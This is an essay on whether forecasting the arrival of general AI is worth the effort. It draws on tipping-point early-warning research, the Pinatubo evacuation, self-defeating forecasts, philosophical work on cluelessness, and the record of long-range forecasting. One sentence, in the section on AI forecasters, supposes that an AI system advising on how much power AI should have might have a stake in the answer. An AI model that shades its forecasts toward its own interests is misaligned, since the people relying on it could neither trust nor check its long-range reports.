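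An accurate forecast of when general AI will arrive can be useless if nobody's choice depends on it. *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, made this objection to a prize of up to $1.5 million from the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The prize was for work that substantially changed the fund's probabilities for when general AI would arrive and whether losing control of it would ruin humanity's future. The post suggested that researchers choosing between ways to make AI safe should probably care much more about which ones could work than about dates. If a researcher's estimates already favour working directly on solutions, and she is unlikely to find evidence that would change that, more forecasting is wasted effort.

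That follows from the formula, but so does one commenter's reply that the Future Fund might have moved nearly all its money to AI if its estimate of the danger had risen far enough. The same forecast could therefore be worthless to the researcher and very valuable to the fund. The post's author soon conceded that the facts of a particular case would usually matter more than such general arguments.

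### Predicting an onset without its aftermath

The two-project example depends on someone being able to foresee when a transition will come without foreseeing what follows. An obstetrician, for instance, can predict a birth to within a few weeks without knowing what the child will do for a living. Mathematicians and ecologists have also worked out a general way this can happen.

In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) compare a stable system to a ball at the bottom of a well. Small shocks keep nudging the ball, and the steep sides return it to the bottom. If outside conditions slowly make the well shallower, the ball takes longer to return after each nudge, which is called critical slowing down. Eventually the well is too shallow to hold the ball, and it rolls into another hollow.

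Let x(t) be the distance from the resting state at time t, and suppose that

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

where a is the share of a displacement that remains one step later. With a = 0.5, half of a displacement is gone after one step. With a = 0.9, losing half of it takes between six and seven steps, and with a = 0.99 it takes 69. If the noise has variance σ² and is fresh at each step, the variance of x(t+1) is a² times the variance of x(t), plus σ². It settles at the value V where V = a²V + σ², which gives

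V = σ²/(1 − a²)

With σ² = 1, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3 to 50 as a goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99. The correlation between one value and the next equals a, so it rises too. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) gives this derivation and shows the effect in a model of a harvested population. Raising the harvest rate from a safe level to one near the threshold increased the standard deviation of the population from 0.016 to 0.091, and the correlation between successive values from 0.76 to 0.90.

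All these measurements come from the present state, so an observer can watch a climb towards 1 without knowing which state the system will move to. At most, she can learn that the system is becoming easier to tip. The moment of transition remains hard to predict because, as Scheffer and colleagues point out, a chance shock will often push a system over before it reaches the threshold.

AI progress does not stay near a resting state, so there is little reason to look for this particular signal in it. The theory is still relevant because it shows that the start of a transition can be partly predictable even when what follows is not.

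### How well the signals work

*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) describes one of the best tests of early warning signals, in which researchers gradually added top predators to a lake over three years to destabilise its food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete, though the food web was already reorganising by then. Scheffer and colleagues also cite an analysis that found rising autocorrelation before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past. Dakos and colleagues reviewed two decades of real-world studies and found that early warnings had performed well in most of them.

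Those successes don't show how often the signals give false alarms, because a signal that appears before every collapse may also appear where nothing collapses. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, noted that earlier tests had looked almost exclusively at systems that did go through a transition. They sorted plankton records from nine lakes into 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that didn't. The best family of methods had a 59% chance of classifying a monthly series correctly and a 71% chance with a yearly one, but both estimates were so uncertain that they were consistent with random guessing.

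A machine-learning model called EWSNet correctly identified 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but only 20% of the stable ones. A version that used rescaled data correctly identified 77% of the stable series, but only 12% of those heading for a transition.

The value of such an alarm depends on how much it changes the probability of a transition. In these data about 15% of the series were heading for one. At the first version's error rates, an alarm raises that probability to 17%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to 7%. A lake manager should intervene if the probability of a transition is greater than the cost of intervening divided by the loss she would prevent. The model is therefore worth consulting only if that ratio lies between 7% and 17%. At 3% she should intervene even without an alarm, and at 50% she should leave the lake alone even if there is one.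 O'Brien and colleagues see some merit in the model where missing a transition does more harm than intervening needlessly. That is right up to a point, but if missing one does enough harm, she should intervene whether or not there is an alarm.

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for honeybees, using temperature records from ten hives in northern Italy. Five hives were heavily infested with a parasitic mite and eventually collapsed, while beekeepers treated the other five, which survived. Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives.

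The researchers measured how well each signal separated the two groups on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With readings every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38, while a fall in average temperature scored 0.66. Ten hives are too few to trust these scores much, but the signals also performed poorly in the researchers' simulations, where they became statistically detectable only after about 1,600 days of data.

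An approaching threshold is hard to detect partly because each reading near it mostly repeats the one before, so a long record contains little independent evidence. For estimating the variance, 1,000 readings are equivalent to about 105 independent ones when the correlation between successive readings, a, is 0.9, and to about ten when a is 0.99. As the system gets closer to tipping, an observer therefore needs more data to be sure of it.

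Some transitions give no warning of this kind. A rare, violent shock can push a system out of a state that is as stable as ever. A sudden and permanent change in outside conditions, such as a new technology reaching an industry from elsewhere, also gives no warning. Even a slow approach to a threshold can go unnoticed. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that when a system has several interacting variables, the usual signals may appear only very close to the threshold. If one system drives another, there may be a warning for the first and none for the second, as happened in some of the models in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025).

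The signal can also mislead. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026), a review of the ecological evidence, describes systems that recover from shocks faster as they approach a transition, so that variance falls. *Ruelle–Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (2026) describes a source of false alarms. If the shocks themselves are correlated and their pattern changes over time, recovery appears to slow when it hasn't.

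### Ten weeks at Mount Pinatubo

In the hives, an ordinary symptom of a weak colony did better than the general theory. Forecasters who understand a particular system can do better still, as volcanologists did in the Philippines in 1991.

On 2 April 1991 Mount Pinatubo, which had been dormant for 500 years, began to produce steam explosions and earthquakes, which the US Geological Survey (USGS 1997) attributes to molten rock rising from more than 20 miles down. Scientists from the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology started monitoring the mountain immediately and soon declared a danger zone with a radius of 10 kilometres. Within a few weeks USGS scientists joined them with portable instruments, and the team also studied the volcano's past eruptions. When the team concluded from its data that a huge eruption was imminent, it issued urgent warnings, and the authorities moved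 more than 75,000 people, by USGS's count, to safety. On 15 June Pinatubo erupted for more than ten hours and filled valleys with up to 600 feet of ash.

About a million people lived in the region. According to USGS's *Benefits of Volcano Monitoring Far Outweigh Costs* (1997), the eruption killed about 250 people in the lowlands. Some 20,000 Aeta highlanders lived on the slopes, and all but about 20 got out. The two institutes credit their forecasts with saving at least 5,000 lives, and possibly 20,000.

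They also estimate that at least $250 million in property was saved, much of it aircraft and equipment at two American bases. Forecasting the eruption and responding to the volcano cost less than $1.5 million, earlier research and instruments roughly $15 million, and evacuating, housing and feeding people about $40 million, for a total of about $56 million. USGS claims that the property savings alone were at least five times the total cost. Its minimum figure gives a ratio of about 4.5, so "at least five" is a slight exaggeration, but the forecast clearly paid for itself even without counting the lives saved.

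The same figures show that a much vaguer warning would still have justified the evacuation. Spending $40 million to protect $250 million of property is worthwhile if the chance of an eruption is above about 16%. USGS mentions that other cost-benefit studies have valued a life at between $100,000 and $1 million. If we add 5,000 lives at the lower value, the threshold drops to about 5%, and at the higher value it drops below 1%.

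The two institutes' assessment calls for some caution, because they were judging their own work and nobody can observe how many people would have died without a warning. USGS accepts that some of the Aeta might have left on their own. Hoblitt, a volcanologist interviewed in Live Science's *Pinatubo*, credits much of the success to the volcano's steady escalation, which gave people time to react. The danger also continued after June, and mudflows in later rainy seasons helped raise the death toll from 200 or 300 to more than 700.

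The scientists needed to know what hot ash does to people in its path, but not how the region would recover or that the bases would soon return to Philippine control. If they had known only that something enormous was coming, and not whether it was safer to stay or to leave, the date would have been of little use. Volcanologists could work out the danger from other eruptions and from Pinatubo's own past, whereas forecasters of an unprecedented transition have much less to draw on.

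### When a warning changes the outcome

Nothing the scientists announced could affect the volcano, but many other forecasts do affect what they describe. *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) discusses a standard example from the philosophical literature, in which an agricultural economist predicts a low price for wheat. Farmers who believe the forecast plant something else, so less wheat reaches the market and the price stays up, making the forecast wrong. Similarly, Scheffer and colleagues remark that traders who discover a predictable pattern in financial markets make money from it until it disappears.

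A high forecast of a disaster can make it less likely, and a low one can make it more likely. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* argues that this sometimes makes an accurate prediction impossible. For example, suppose a disaster has a 50% chance of happening if the government does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the government will act only if forecasters announce a chance of 20% or more. Announcing 20% or more lowers the true chance to 5%, while announcing less leaves it at 50%, so no forecast they announce can be correct.

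If the government's response increased gradually with the announced probability, some forecast would be correct. For example, if announcing a probability p makes the true chance 0.5 − 0.45p, forecasters who announce 34% will be right. But they would have a reason to exaggerate, because announcing 100% would cut the true chance to 5%, at least until people stopped believing them.

Scores can be misleading here too. Suppose a forecaster tells the government that acts at 20% that the chance of disaster is 50% each time, which is the correct probability if nobody acts. Her warnings prevent nine disasters in ten. Yet over many cases her Brier score is 0.25, the same as if she knew nothing and always answered 50%. A colleague who announces 5% each time scores worse, at 0.45, because the government ignores the danger and half the disasters happen. Anyone who looked only at the forecaster's score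 would conclude that the government could do without her. She can prevent this mistake by stating what each number assumes, 50% if the government does nothing and 5% if it acts.

Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. If the companies building AI believe a rival is about to succeed, they may hurry, and the transition may come sooner. The rule that information never has negative value then no longer holds, because it assumes that a person can ignore a forecast and be no worse off for having heard it. That is true when only she hears it and her actions don't affect the event. The research group with two projects is in roughly that position, but a government that publishes its forecast of the transition is not, because the companies will read it too.

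A forecast of when an AI transition will happen is therefore harder to score than a forecast of when a volcano will erupt. If forecasters warn that the transition is five years away, governments slow it down, and it takes fifteen, the forecast will look wrong by ten years whether or not it was a good one. To judge it, someone would have to estimate when the transition would have come without the warning, much as the two institutes had to estimate how many people would have died around Pinatubo without one.

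## When most of what matters lies after the transition

The research group with two projects could ignore everything after the transition because it expected those later effects to be the same whichever project it chose. Often there is no reason to expect that. If the world after the transition lasts far longer than the world before it, or holds far more people, nearly all the consequences of what people do now may come after the transition. A critic of forecasting can then object that any gain before the transition is negligible. The critic can add that the later effects of acting on a forecast might be good or bad and larger than that gain, so nobody can tell whether the forecast did any good.

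Suppose a forecast leads a government to switch to a policy that produces 10 more units of human welfare before the transition than its old policy would have. After the transition, the effects of the two policies differ by an unknown amount between −1,000 and +1,000 units.

The complaint about size is weak, because a gain of 10 is worth having even if it is small next to 1,000. The government should pass it up only if it knows of a better use for the same effort, and not knowing what happens after the transition doesn't help it find one.

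The complaint about direction is harder to answer. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the later difference be +1,000 with probability p, and otherwise −1,000. The expected advantage of the new policy is then

10 + 1,000p − 1,000(1 − p) = 2,000p − 990

which is positive if p is above 0.495. If the government thinks both outcomes equally likely, p is 0.5, the later effects cancel, and the new policy is worth 10. If it can say only that p lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected advantage could be anything from −190 to +210, and it can't rank the policies. A somewhat better forecast of the years before the transition wouldn't help, because raising the gain from 10 to 20 only lowers the threshold to 0.49. The gain would have to exceed 200 before the new policy came out ahead across the whole range.

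The value of the forecast therefore depends on whether the government should express its ignorance as one number or as a range. Philosophers had been debating a closely related question for years in their work on cluelessness, the condition of having no grounds to say which of two acts has the better total consequences.

### Mirror-image stories

The philosopher James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) set out his argument. Any act that affects which people are born has enormous consequences that nobody can trace. Many of the most important acts do this directly, and a great many trivial ones do it indirectly. We can therefore foresee only a tiny part of what follows from our acts, and if consequentialism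 is true, we can hardly ever tell whether we are acting rightly. We could not even tell whether Hitler acted wrongly in starting the Holocaust. Since we plainly can, Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

Greaves accepts much of this in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child later does is partly a result of your stopping. The number of altered lives grows with each generation, so these effects don't die away like ripples on a pond, as earlier philosophers had hoped.

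We also can't expect the actual effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to add 1 or subtract 1, the total will typically be about 100 away from zero, and has only about a 9% chance of being within 10 of zero. This typical distance grows in proportion to the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that we can never be much more than 50% confident that one act will turn out better than another.

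Her answer is to compare expected consequences, where these effects do cancel. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, but it is equally plausible that walking past would. If you give both possibilities the same probability, they add nothing to the expected difference between helping and not helping. The government could reason the same way. If it spreads its probability evenly between −1,000 and +1,000, it has only a 50.5% chance of having picked the better policy, but the expected advantage is still 10.

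This depends on giving equal probabilities to possibilities when no evidence favours either, and Lenman rejects that principle. Careless use of it does lead to contradictions. Suppose you know only that somebody will take a book from a shelf. The chance that it is red is 1/2 if you divide the possibilities into red and not red, and 1/8 if you list eight colours. Greaves replies that this rules out only the unrestricted principle. Someone who refused all such reasoning could not give heads a probability of 1/2 on a coin she had never examined, or learn anything from a medical trial, because the statistics require a neutral starting point. So we already rely on the principle when the possibilities are clearly alike, and the two stories about the dictator are clearly alike too.

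Lenman's image of the ocean adds less than it seems to. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum that borrows his title, argues that ordinary judgements of expected value still hold when there are high stakes we cannot see. The MIT notes similarly argue that a single life is worth no less when other lives are also at stake.

### When there are reasons on both sides

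Greaves thinks a different kind of case is much more troubling. Charity evaluators recommend giving out bednets because the nets prevent children from dying of malaria. Saving those children also changes the size of the population, both directly and by affecting how many children families later have. There are serious arguments that the world is overpopulated and serious arguments that it has too few people. If either view is right, the effect on population might matter more than the lives saved. The arguments on the two sides are of different kinds, and nobody knows how to weigh them, so giving the two views equal probability would be just as arbitrary as a 60–40 split.

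People who want to influence the AI transition are usually in this position. A law that slows AI development might give researchers time to make the systems safe, but it might also let developers who ignore the law take the lead. These two possible effects are not symmetrical.

Oddly, this makes Vinge's strong claim less of a problem for forecasters than the milder one. If nobody could know anything about the world after the transition, we could assume that our choices' effects on it balance out, as in the old lady's case, and the gain of 10 would decide the matter. Someone who can foresee a little of that world has specific reasons for hope and for worry, and she can't assume that they balance.

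For cases like the bednets, Greaves explores the idea that a rational person should hold a set of probability functions, one for each reasonable way of weighing the evidence. Which actions are permissible then depends on the decision rule. If p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, a liberal rule permits both of the government's policies because neither is worse on every probability in the set, while a restrictive rule permits neither because each is worse on at least one. Greaves prefers a third rule, on which it is indeterminate which policy is permissible. She thinks this best explains why such choices feel more uncomfortable than choosing between two options known to be equally good.

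She qualifies this argument by noting that choosing a career or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and that most people make these choices without being paralysed. She also accepts that the sceptic may be right, in which case a rational person simply settles on a number and acts on it.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of case fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. *Clues for Consequentialists* argues from statistical theory that Lenman was too pessimistic, because we have good reason to think that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences. That argument is more reassuring about kindness to strangers than about a transition, since a pattern is useful evidence only while the regularities behind it hold.

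### Adding effects nobody has thought of

Cluelessness gets worse if some of the important consequences have never occurred to anyone. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, builds an argument on this kind of unawareness. It concerns impartial altruists, people who want to do the most good for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. It goes roughly as follows:

1. To prefer act A to act B on impartial grounds, you need a reason to expect that an idealised version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
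2. If your understanding of the consequences is too coarse, you have no reason to expect this of A, or of B, or to expect a tie.
3. Because of unawareness, everyone's understanding of every pair of acts is that coarse.
4. So nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any act to any other.

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way unknown effects point is different from knowing that the two directions balance, so our ignorance doesn't justify assuming that the effects cancel. Suppose a safety researcher discovers that her method has a harmful side effect. She should now suspect that there are more like it, so the effects she hasn't discovered no longer look symmetrical. People also tend to think of hypotheses that interest them, so the ones they miss are an unrepresentative sample.

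An earlier part of his series, *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025), proposes a wider version of expected value to deal with this. You evaluate each option under every plausible way of filling in the vague outcomes, and rank one option above another only if it is better under all of them. Each way of filling in the details gives the government a different p, and the government has to suspend judgement if some of those values are below 0.495 and others are above it.

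Defenders of a single number say that the government has to choose something, so it may as well use its best guess. DiGiovanni replies that being forced to choose doesn't show which option has better consequences. He seems right, but a forced choice still needs some basis, and his argument leaves the impartial altruist without one.

Premise 3 is the most doubtful. Ngo objects that people are also unaware of some possibilities in everyday decisions, yet presumably aren't clueless when making them. DiGiovanni answers that understanding is too coarse when the verdict depends on arbitrary choices about the missing details. He thinks this rarely happens with everyday problems but does happen when the aim is to promote the good of the whole universe, partly because altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps. That criterion is reasonable, but it makes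 the dispute about how wide the range for p should be. If the government could justify a range of 0.5 to 0.6, the new policy would be better at every value in it. Nobody has a method for measuring the width, and a history of reversals suggests only that the range should be wide.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) tries to make the problem measurable by treating unawareness as a lack of time to think. A person may know the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply, and on this model she can put a limit on how much she is missing. The model suits a chess player better than someone facing a transition, who may also lack the facts. The eleventh-century man with the sketch of an air conditioner, for example, would not have understood it by thinking longer.

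In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum ran an essay competition for critiques of the argument, which drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). Elliott Thornley won. The judges saw promise in the winning essays, but according to *Results* they were not significantly persuaded, and they withheld a prize of up to $50,000. DiGiovanni was one of the three judges, so this is weak evidence that the argument withstood the critiques.

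Even if DiGiovanni's argument held, its scope would be limited. DiGiovanni says that only impartial altruism and other value systems that count very distant effects lose their guidance. Honesty and compassion still give people reasons to act. A hospital has a duty to the patients it will treat this winter, and its managers can use a flu forecast without estimating its very distant effects. Most people who use forecasts, including most governments, have limited responsibilities of this kind. The argument is a problem for people who make forecasts to improve the whole future.

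### Setting the unknown effects aside

One response, called bracketing, would restore some guidance even to impartial altruists. They would set aside the effects about which they are clueless and compare acts by the rest. The government would ignore the range from −1,000 to +1,000 and choose the new policy for its gain of 10. DiGiovanni notes that anyone who accepts this as an impartial justification should arguably prioritize causes with near-term benefits. Forecasts of the years before the transition would then be as valuable as they seemed.

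The trouble is deciding what counts as one effect. Suppose a reform brings a known benefit of 10 to the capital. It also moves wealth between the north and the south of the country, in a direction nobody can predict and by up to 1,000, and the south pays 15 in administrative costs. The government is clueless about the effect on the north and equally clueless about the effect on the south. If it brackets each region separately, only the 10 remains and the reform looks good. If it considers the two regions together, the transfer cancels, leaving a certain loss of 15, and the reform is worth −5. The facts are the same both times. (One essay that tied for second place in the competition defends a "bottom-up", person-centred form of bracketing. Settling on persons as the units would say how to divide up the effects, but a version of this example with one northerner and one southerner gives the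 same result.)

Bracketing can also let a small change in the evidence reverse a decision. Suppose p lies between 0.3 and 0.501. Almost every value in that range implies that the new policy will do great harm later, but the very top of the range implies a small benefit. The government is therefore clueless about the later effects, so it brackets them and adopts the policy for its gain of 10. Now a minor piece of evidence lowers the top of the range to 0.49. The later effects are harmful at every remaining value, so the government has to count them, and the policy's expected advantage falls to between −390 and −10. The government should now reject the policy, although the top of the range moved by only about one percentage point. Setting unknown effects aside is sensible when the reasons on each side are at least roughly matched, but it is hard to defend as a general rule.

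### Whether there is any point in steering

Bostrom objects that total unpredictability would leave people no reason to steer. This refutes the strong claim only if people do have such a reason, and most who believe they do believe it because they think they can foresee some results of steering. For example, they expect a superintelligence to treat people better if its builders gave it decent values than if its builders did not care. The strong claim denies that they can foresee this, so a consistent defender can accept Bostrom's conclusion and give up on steering. Lenman's argument about the Holocaust has a similar form but a much firmer premise, since almost everyone is surer that Hitler acted wrongly than they are of any theory about consequences.

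Bostrom's argument shows what follows if the future after the transition is totally unpredictable, but leaves open whether it is. The argument is a problem for anyone who, like Vinge in 1993, accepts total unpredictability but still wants to shape what happens after the transition. Someone who really accepts it should stop trying to do that and work on things whose benefits arrive before the transition, where forecasts still help.

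### What might last

Steering the future takes less foresight if some effects persist. We can predict that a species extinct in 2050 will still be extinct in 2150, barring some way of bringing it back, without predicting the politics of 2150. A constitution that is very hard to amend may outlast everyone who understood why it was written that way. An act can also keep options open and leave the decision to people who will know more, as a law with an expiry date does.

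The value of a lasting effect depends mostly on how fast it decays. Suppose an act raises the chance of establishing an institution by one in a thousand, and the institution would do 100 units of good a year. The act's expected benefit is 0.1 units a year while the institution lasts. If the institution has a constant chance r of collapsing each year, the expected total is about 0.1/r, which is 2 units when r is 5%, 10 when r is 1%, and 100 when r is 0.1%. The act could therefore be much worse or much better than a certain gain of 10 units now, depending on a rate that nobody has measured for the world after a transition.

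The transition itself might destroy the institution, but most of the institution's expected value can still come afterwards. Suppose the transition comes in ten years, the institution has a 1% chance of collapse each year until then, and it has only a 10% chance of surviving the change. If it does survive, AI systems help to enforce its rules, and its yearly chance of collapse falls to 0.1%. The ten years before the transition then contribute about 10% of the institution's expected value, and the time after it contributes about 90%.

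If the good done each year also grows, the rate of collapse matters even more. A civilisation spreading through space at a constant speed fills a volume that grows with the cube of time. If the good done each year grows in proportion to that volume, the expected total is proportional to 1/r⁴, where r is the rate of collapse, so halving r multiplies the total by 16. Calculations like this can make almost any small chance of a permanent effect look more important than anything that happens this century. But r is a guess, and if it is off by a factor of ten, the answer changes by a factor of 10,000.

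Knowing that an effect will persist also helps us estimate its size, but not whether it is good or bad. A bad rule that AI systems enforce will last as long as a good one. DiGiovanni argues that unawareness undermines even attempts to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, although survival seems the safest goal because extinct people cannot correct their mistakes. One can doubt that it is reasonable to think human survival is bad on the whole, but his argument is more convincing for particular projects, which can cause what they were meant to prevent.

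This changes which questions are worth forecasting. For example, "Will this treaty still bind its members once AI systems run their armed forces?" is about the world after the transition, but answering it takes much less knowledge than describing that world.

### Waiting for a better forecaster

If present forecasters can predict so little, it might be best to save money and keep options open until better ones exist. DiGiovanni mentions saving resources as one of the cautious strategies his argument might not apply to. The better forecasters may well be AI systems, and they might arrive soon.

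Waiting can be the right choice even when nobody can rank the other options. Suppose an AI treaty is worth +100 if it works and −100 if it backfires, and the chance that it works is somewhere between 40% and 60%. Signing now is worth between −20 and +20, and refusing is worth 0, so a government can't tell which is better. If an AI system will later predict with 80% accuracy whether the treaty will work, the government can wait and sign only if the system predicts success. Waiting is then worth 0.4 × 80 − 0.6 × 20 = 20 at the bottom of the range and 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 20 = 40 at the top, and it beats both refusing and signing now at every probability in between.

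This assumes that the treaty will still be on offer and that waiting has no unknown effects. If the chance that the offer stays open is w, waiting is worth at most 40w, at the top of the range, and beats signing now across the whole range only if w is above 50%. The more confident the government already is, the less it gains by waiting. If it puts the chance of success at 70%, signing now is worth 40 and waiting is worth 50w, so it should wait only if w is above 80%. Even with a perfect forecaster, the government should wait only if w is above about 57%.

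AI systems have not yet clearly caught up with the best human forecasters. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus ran four quarterly contests between a team of its top human forecasters and a team of the best bots, on questions whose answers nobody yet knew. The humans led every time, by between 9 and 20 points on the site's scale, although chance could explain their lead in one quarter. In May 2026 the human experts still ranked above every individual bot on the site's leaderboard. On the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 in late 2025 and GPT-4.5 had 0.101 (lower is better). Some researchers have claimed parity, but most of them tested their systems on questions that had already been settled, where the answers can leak in through training data or search results.

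The gap between bots and experts may close soon or already have closed. If Metaculus's results continue along a straight line, bots will overtake the experts around June 2027. The institute's own extrapolation gives November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. The team contests used systems that are now more than a year old, so their results are weak evidence about the newest ones.

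Winning these contests would still not show that a system can forecast across a transition. Contest questions have to resolve soon enough for the organisers to score them, so they can't test forecasts twenty years ahead. An AI system might predict next year's elections far better than people do, yet be no better than they are at predicting what follows its own arrival. Its users would have to take its long-range forecasts partly on trust, and if they are using it to decide how much power AI systems should have, they need to be sure that it has no stake in the answer.

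Some preparation has to happen before we have really good AI forecasters. Two companies that don't know which of them will build the more capable system can agree now to share the benefits. Once one of them is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Courts and regulators take years to set up, and if AI progress is fast, the time between the first really good AI forecaster and the transition may be shorter than that. Other decisions, such as how to divide up resources in space, can probably wait, as long as nobody takes those resources first.

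A government that wants to postpone decisions until better forecasters arrive therefore has to rely on its current forecasters to estimate which decisions will still be open by then.

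## How far ahead forecasts have been accurate, and whether they were used

Researchers have tested human forecasters carefully up to about five years ahead, but only sparsely beyond that. Many longer published forecasts are too vague to score, as Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains. Others are precise but depend on statistics that may no longer be reliable when the forecast falls due. The useful evidence comes from studies that fixed their questions in advance.

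### One to five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large study of this kind, published in 2005. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that it covered about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. For one question about economic growth, each expert divided ten points among growth below 1.75%, from 1.75% to 3.25%, and above 3.25% (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*).

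The experts were overconfident. According to a review of *Superforecasting*, a later book on Tetlock's work, about 15% of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27% of their "sure things" did not. If they gave these sure things a probability of 100%, their Brier score on them was about 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50%.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) disputes the finding that made an earlier study of expert forecasts famous, that experts do no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts. Specialists in that study struggled to beat well-read people from other fields, and often failed to beat a rule that projected past frequencies. They also became less accurate the further ahead they forecast, and their accuracy fell faster for some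 regions and subjects than for others. But the questions ran only one, three or five years ahead, so the study couldn't show that forecasting is futile beyond that.

The study also did not show how good forecasters can get, because its experts were anonymous and had nothing to win. In 2011 a research agency of the US intelligence services started a contest in which five research programmes competed on more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Most were about events months to a year ahead. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. Its best method of combining volunteers' forecasts put the probability on the right side of 50% in 86% of daily forecasts, and beat the plain average of untrained volunteers working alone by 60%.

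Each year the project moved the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams of "superforecasters". If they had merely been lucky, their scores should have slipped back towards the average the following year, and they didn't. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* cites a finding that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. On these questions, choosing better people bought at least 200 days of extra foresight, though AI Impacts warns that the same might not hold for other kinds of question. (A popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% is shakier. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* points out that the researchers picked the winning formula for combining forecasts after seeing the results.)

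### Twenty-five years, on slow questions

Tetlock had also asked small groups to forecast much further ahead. He asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secessions. The last forecast periods ended in 2022.

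Tetlock and colleagues scored only subjects that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. They also left out countries where the answer was obvious, such as Iceland. The table gives the average Brier scores. The "guess" is the score someone would get if they knew what share of the list would change and gave every item that probability.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
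| **Nuclear status:** share that changed | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Guess | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| **Borders:** share that changed | 10% | 13% | 23% |
| Guess | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Even for forecasts 25 years ahead, the nuclear specialists' error was half that of the guess. On average they had given a probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't. One of them wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

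Borders were harder. Specialists did no better than anyone else, and by 25 years both groups' error was only about 12% below that of the guess. Tetlock and colleagues extended the curves and estimated that border forecasters would sink to the level of a constant 50% answer just after 50 years, while nuclear specialists would still beat it after 100. But a constant 50% is a very weak opponent here. Someone who said that no border would ever change would have scored 0.23 at 25 years and so beaten it without knowing anything. Measured against the guess in the table, the border forecasters had nearly reached their horizon at 25 years. (The guess does have an unfair advantage, since nobody in 1997 knew that 23% of the items would change.)

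Some of the long-range error came from bad arithmetic. If an event has a constant 10% risk in each five-year period, its risk over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Most people whose five-year forecast was 10% or more raised their longer-range forecasts by less than this formula gives. Averaging many people's forecasts helped most at 25 years. Correcting the arithmetic and averaging forecasts are both fairly easy, so the scores in the table are probably not the best that people could do.

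There is very little evidence for the nuclear result, however. All the changes came from three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and had to answer in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues say a sceptic could attribute the result to easy questions in a calm period.

Another question they asked in 1997, about the use of a nuclear weapon in combat, shows how much a quiet period can inflate forecasters' scores. The nuclear specialists on average gave it a 5% chance within ten years, and the others 13%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. But if the true chance was above 9%, the midpoint between the two forecasts, the non-specialists had the better forecast despite their worse score. Nobody can find out the true chance, because history ran only once. If a nuclear weapon had been used in combat in those ten years, the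 specialists' average score on the 10- and 25-year questions would have been 0.85, against 0.73 for the others (lower is better). A long record of accuracy in quiet times may therefore favour the people a transition would surprise most.

### Forecasts of AI

Forecasts of AI have a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions, made since the 1950s, of when machines would match humans. About a third of the 62 expert predictions put the date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by journalists and other amateurs. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and those showed a similar pattern.

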